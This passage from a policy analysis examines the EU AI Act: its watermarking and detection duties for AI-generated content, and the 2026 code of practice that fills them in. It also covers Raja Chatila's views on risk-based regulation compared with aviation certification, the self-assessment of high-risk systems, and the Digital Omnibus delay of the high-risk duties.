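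A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, fills in the details.

| | 2023 proposal | Article 50(2) | Code of practice, for those who sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developer of the foundation model | Provider of the AI system | Provider of the AI system; model developers may join |
| Condition of release | Proof of a reliable detector | None | None |
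| Public detector | Free to all | Not mentioned | Free as a rule |
| Method | Developer's choice | Machine-readable marking of some kind | Signed metadata and watermarks; logs optional |

The feasibility clause allows for times when evasion is ahead of detection, but it also lets companies argue that better detection is not yet possible. The Act places the duty further down the supply chain than the proposal would have. A company that builds a homework helper on another developer's model must ensure that the essays it produces are marked as AI-generated, though the model's developer may be better able to mark them. The first draft of the code would have required developers who signed it to build marking into their models, but the final version only encourages this, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

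### Evidence of influence

The group behind the proposal has claimed more influence for it over time. In July 2023 they wrote that one of Parliament's amendments, on transparency about AI-generated content, "appears to make reference" to the kind of mechanism they wanted. By October they described the amendment as a reference to their own proposal. Knott told an audience in 2024 that the Act had "incorporated" the proposal, and the follow-up paper describes the proposal and allied efforts as influential.

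Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, before the July report came out, so the report can have influenced them only if a version had circulated earlier. It is more likely to have influenced the final text, which the institutions negotiated later that year. That text requires output to be detectable, which the 2021 proposal did not. Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also lists "logging methods" among the possible techniques, and few others had promoted these. The mention of watermarks is much weaker evidence of influence, because large AI companies, Chinese regulators and the French committee had all backed them by then. Some influence is plausible, but all the claims of it come from people who made the detector proposal.

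The 2023 paper has a clearer link to the code through its second author, Dino Pedreschi. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, appointed him vice-chair of the group that drafted the rules for providers, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*. The code then restored the free public detector that Article 50(2) leaves out.

### The code of practice and how well detection works

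The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026) writes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has ended and that providers who do not comply risk the same maximum fines as developers of general-purpose AI models.

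Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out what signatories must do. They generally need two layers of marking, because no single technique is good enough alone. Plain text needs only one, since it cannot carry metadata, and texts under 200 tokens need no watermark. Small providers may charge heavy users of an expensive detector, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get free, unlimited access. By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that people need not try each company's tool in turn. This is close to the combined service the 2023 authors envisaged. Their preferred method was logging, which an early draft of the code required "where necessary" and the final code makes optional.

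The code is also the best recent guide to how well detection works, because its drafters drew on studies of the technology that the AI Office had commissioned. Slaughter and May report that tools for finding AI content that has lost its marking are optional under the code, because they are not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards. This supports the 2023 argument that detectors need the developer's help. But the code also gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example of a less reliable mechanism, according to the law firm PLMJ. A pupil's essay, the proposal's first example, is free-form text and so remains one of the hardest cases.

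Most of the large Western developers have accepted the code. The European Commission (2026) counted 103 signatories to the providers' section by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Meta. Meta had refused to sign the 2025 code for general-purpose AI models. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text by influencing the choice of words, without adding hidden characters or anything that identifies the user. Critics objected that watermarking must make the writing worse. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Pedreschi and Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the providers' group, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code exempts them.

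Even when a detector is available, readers have to think of using it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only software can read. The 2024 paper proposed requiring social media companies to run detectors on everything users post and to label what they find, whereas the code only encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

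## Chatila on the risk-based approach since adoption, 2024–2026

In 2023 Chatila had argued about what to add to the AI Act. In a Carnegie Council interview on 15 May 2024, six days before the Council of the EU approved the final text, he discussed its risk-based approach. The Carnegie Council's summary describes "a focus on safety-first approaches over risk-focused frameworks", with aviation as a parallel. That wording is the host's, but Chatila objected in the interview that damage to democracy is hard to measure. He had publicly urged the EU to adopt the Act six months earlier, and he was not opposing it in the interview.

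### Safety and risk

Aviation authorities also reason about risk, so the contrast is less sharp than the summary suggests. They rank failures by severity and set a maximum probability for each level. In a large airliner, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

The AI Act also combines probability and severity, but EU legislators used risk to decide which AI systems need a check before sale, while aviation authorities use it to decide how safe each part of an aircraft has to be. A passenger seat and a flight computer both need approval, though the computer needs far more evidence. Under the Act, a chatbot that takes pizza orders needs no conformity assessment. "Safety first" probably means something close to the aviation rule that a maker must show a product is safe before anyone uses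 it. This fits what Chatila said about trusting the process behind a plane.

Aviation's history partly supports him. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, engineers developed system safety in the 1950s because aircraft had become too complex to protect by tracing chains of events and calculating risks. They began to study machines, people and procedures together. But Mykel Kochenderfer, an aeronautics professor interviewed by Stanford University (2025), describes decades of incremental improvement that involved taking risks. Much of the process that Chatila admires came out of accidents. As he observes, a company can release an AI model to the whole world at once, which is a good reason not to learn the same way with AI.

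### What a high-risk system must satisfy

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU law already requires outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The second covers a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and border control. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The provider decides whether this exemption applies and must document its decision.

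The data checks, documentation and human oversight that the Act requires for recruitment software apply to every high-risk system. André's July 2024 slides, *The AI Act and its impact on the aviation sector*, list further duties. The provider must manage risks to users and to the people the system affects, give clear information to the organisations that use it, ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and run a quality management system that covers these duties.

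In the conformity assessment, the provider or an outside body checks the evidence against these requirements. If the system passes, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. After sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

Providers assess most of the listed uses themselves. The only listed systems that may need a "notified body", a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments, are biometric systems, such as those that identify faces. Notified bodies have a larger role for products, but even there they are not always required. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It confirms that where product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, the manufacturer can still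 do so after adding high-risk AI.

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. They matter a great deal because the Act is vague. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a recruitment company can learn how to measure that only from a standard.

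### Compared with certifying an aircraft

| | Large airliner | Medical device with high-risk AI | Recruitment software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before use | The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Usually a notified body | The vendor |
| Against what | Detailed specifications, with numerical limits on failures | Medical device law and the AI Act | The AI Act's general requirements |
| With what evidence | Safety analysis, ground and flight tests, traceable software development | Clinical evidence, documentation, an audit of the quality system | The vendor's own tests and documentation |
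| After a major design change | New approval | New assessment | New self-assessment |

Even an aviation authority cannot establish the one-in-a-billion figure by testing. As a rule of thumb, if a product runs for *n* hours without failing, its failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour with 95% confidence. To demonstrate a rate below one failure in a billion hours, an aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours without failing, or about 340,000 years. Authorities therefore also examine how the manufacturer built the system. Engineers trace each requirement to the software that implements it and the tests that cover it, with more rigour where a failure would be worse.

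Machine learning does not fit this method well. Nobody writes a requirement for each of a neural network's parameters, because the network learns them from examples. EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which also requires evidence about the training data and the training process. The industry has been cautious. According to slides presented alongside André's, the first version of its planned standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. Trung Pham of the US Federal Aviation Administration considered it premature even to address AI that keeps learning in flight. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describes hurdles that remain before machine learning can enter safety-critical aircraft systems.

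Aviation has no finished test for AI that a recruitment company could borrow. But an aircraft maker must satisfy the authority with its evidence before it can put a system into service, while a recruitment vendor decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough.

Independent checks can also fail. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A regulator needs enough expertise and staff to challenge the manufacturer, and AI regulators will have trouble finding both.

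The AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, and its own conformity assessment does not apply to them. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, to a similar arrangement. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Chatila has spent his career in robotics but is not known to have commented on this change.

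### What the Act leaves unchecked

The Act already works much like safety law for medical devices, but its protection is much weaker elsewhere. Someone outside the company usually examines the device, the manufacturer has to watch for problems after sale, and an authority can take it off the market.

Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, show the problem with classifying AI systems by use. In slides for a public talk on 11 August 2025, Chatila placed the companion apps Replika and Character.AI beside a 2024 opinion from the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, on emotional attachment to "social" robots. He had sat on the working group for that opinion. The Act bans certain kinds of manipulation, but otherwise a companion chatbot's main duty under the four-level scheme is to disclose that it is a machine, which does little for users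 who already know this and become attached anyway.

Systems that keep changing are another weak point. Ferrario gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak brings in more elderly patients than the software was designed for, so the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Its accuracy stays stable, but its explanations become useless. The provider insists that it is the same system, and many clinicians want a full reassessment. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. A hospital could argue for months about whether its changes require a reassessment.

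Defenders of the risk-based approach can reply that assessing every AI product would make the assessments worse. Aircraft makers introduce a few new designs in a decade, while software companies release and update AI products constantly. Qualified assessors are already scarce, and time they spent on pizza-ordering chatbots would leave less for medical devices. Small companies would also have to pay for paperwork that didn't make anyone safer.

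The other argument for the approach is that its rules do not depend on one technology. A recruitment company has the same duties whether its software uses a neural network or an older form of machine learning, so legislators need not rewrite the law for each new technique. In practice this is only partly true. General-purpose models needed their own rules because they have no single use. Legislators can update a list of uses, but they tend to do so after people have been harmed. In July 2026 they had to add bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, when "nudification" apps had already spread.

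On balance, the argument for sorting AI systems by risk is strong, but the argument for letting vendors assess most high-risk systems themselves is weaker. A reform inspired by aviation regulation could keep the four risk levels and have an outside body assess more of the listed uses. Chatila is not known to have proposed this.

### The August 2025 talk

In the August 2025 talk, Chatila explained the Act to a general audience, largely using the Act's own framing. His slides, which the Breton town of Clohars-Carnoët published, do not include the objections from 2024.

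His examples of prohibited practices included subliminal techniques, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, inferring religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, detecting emotions at work or in education, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Some of these bans are narrower than they appear on his slide. The ban on crime prediction applies to assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits, and the ban on emotion detection has exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

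Chatila listed medical devices, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice as high-risk. He also included transport, although aircraft and cars come under their own laws.

The last slide described the Act as defining legal responsibilities for developing and using AI, and added that standards and certification processes "restent encore à définir" (still remain to be defined). That was a fair summary of the Act's main practical problem a year after it entered into force.

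### Why technical limits matter for certification

Before turning to the law, Chatila spent much of the talk on the weaknesses of AI based on statistical learning, all of which make such systems harder to assess.

A model may have billions of parameters, and nobody can read rules from them the way an engineer reads code, so the assessor has to judge the system mainly by its behaviour.

A system with good average accuracy can still be biased against one group. A recruitment tool that is right 95% of the time overall could be right 97% of the time for nine applicants in ten and only 77% of the time for the rest. An assessor who does not test that group separately will miss the bias.

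A model can do well because of a correlation that happens to hold in its test data but isn't causal. If 3,000 test cases produce no errors, the rule of thumb above puts the error rate below 0.1%, but only for future cases that resemble the test cases. In Ferrario's example, cases during the outbreak do not.

Chatila illustrated neural networks' lack of robustness by showing the audience a well-known experiment in which researchers added slight noise to images that a network had classified correctly, after which it labelled them "ostrich". A correct classification of one image is therefore weak evidence about another that looks identical to a person. In his October 2025 talk, *Enjeux éthiques de l'Intelligence Artificielle et recherche en Sciences de la Vie*, he added that generative systems are sensitive to the wording of a request and do not reliably reproduce their results. An assessor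 who repeats a vendor's test may therefore get a different result.

Chatila's final item, the lack of a rigorous validation and verification process, largely follows from the others. He concluded that these systems are useful but have inherent limitations that cannot be corrected ("ne peuvent être corrigées"), and that critical applications need human supervision. Supervision is a limited safeguard, because a supervisor who cannot see why a model reached its answer may simply approve it.

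The Omnibus, adopted eleven months after the talk, names bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks inherent to AI systems. This is close to Chatila's own list. His view of reasoning has held up less well. In his slides *Enjeux éthiques de l'Intelligence Artificielle générative pour la recherche scientifique*, dated 25 November (Chatila, 2025), he revisited a reasoning example from 2024 with ChatGPT 5.1 but still listed an absence of reasoning "malgré les apparences" (despite appearances). By late 2026, AI systems were proving important open theorems, with proofs that a computer could check line by line.

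This progress does not solve the certification problem. A computer can check a proof without knowing how the AI found it, but there is no equivalent check for a decision to reject a job applicant or give a patient low priority. More capable models may make fewer mistakes, but the assessor will still need evidence of how many they make and who is affected.

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

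The lack of standards, which Chatila had pointed out in August 2025, became the main reason for delaying the law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* reports that Parliament's negotiators resisted this open-ended arrangement. Parliament approved a version with fixed dates on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Texte adopté du Parlement, 1ère lecture/lecture unique* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the duties would have applied.

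| Rules | Chatila's slide, August 2025 | Act as adopted | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as recruitment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

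Chatila's slide gave a single date for all high-risk systems, which was correct only for products.

Legislators attributed the delay to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. They said this had made compliance more expensive than expected. A company cannot easily prove that its system's accuracy is "appropriate" without an agreed way to measure it.

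Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, had already warned that the EU's turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and its credibility in setting international norms. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) recommended that the EU not slow the regulation of high-risk systems. More changes may follow, since the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the digital package as only the first step before a wider review of EU digital law.

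There is a good case for delaying duties that depend on a technical standard, but the Omnibus also postponed duties that do not. An employer needs no standard to tell Khadija, the job applicant in the Le Point op-ed, that software is helping to decide on her application, yet that duty was postponed until December 2027 with the rest.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt for much longer. If a vendor starts selling its recruitment software before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, private employers can keep buying and using it without the vendor ever carrying out a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act as adopted already exempted older systems, but the later start date exempts more of them and gives vendors a reason to avoid improvements that would count as significant. Aviation also lets older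 designs fly under older rules, but those designs had to pass certification at the time.

No comment by Chatila on the postponement, or on the wider campaign for simplification and competitiveness, has been found. In his slides of 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission's proposal, he calls the expert group's seven requirements the "ethical foundation" of the Act and does not mention the Omnibus. In both autumn talks he repeated the French digital ethics committee's 2023 call for a monitoring agency for generative AI. The November reading list also includes a *Nature* article arguing for an independent scientific body to test and certify such systems, but its inclusion does not show that he endorses it.

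His remark that standards were still missing could support arguments for or against a delay. Someone who puts safety first might accept a delay so that certificates are meaningful when issued, or might ask why the products can stay on sale in the meantime.
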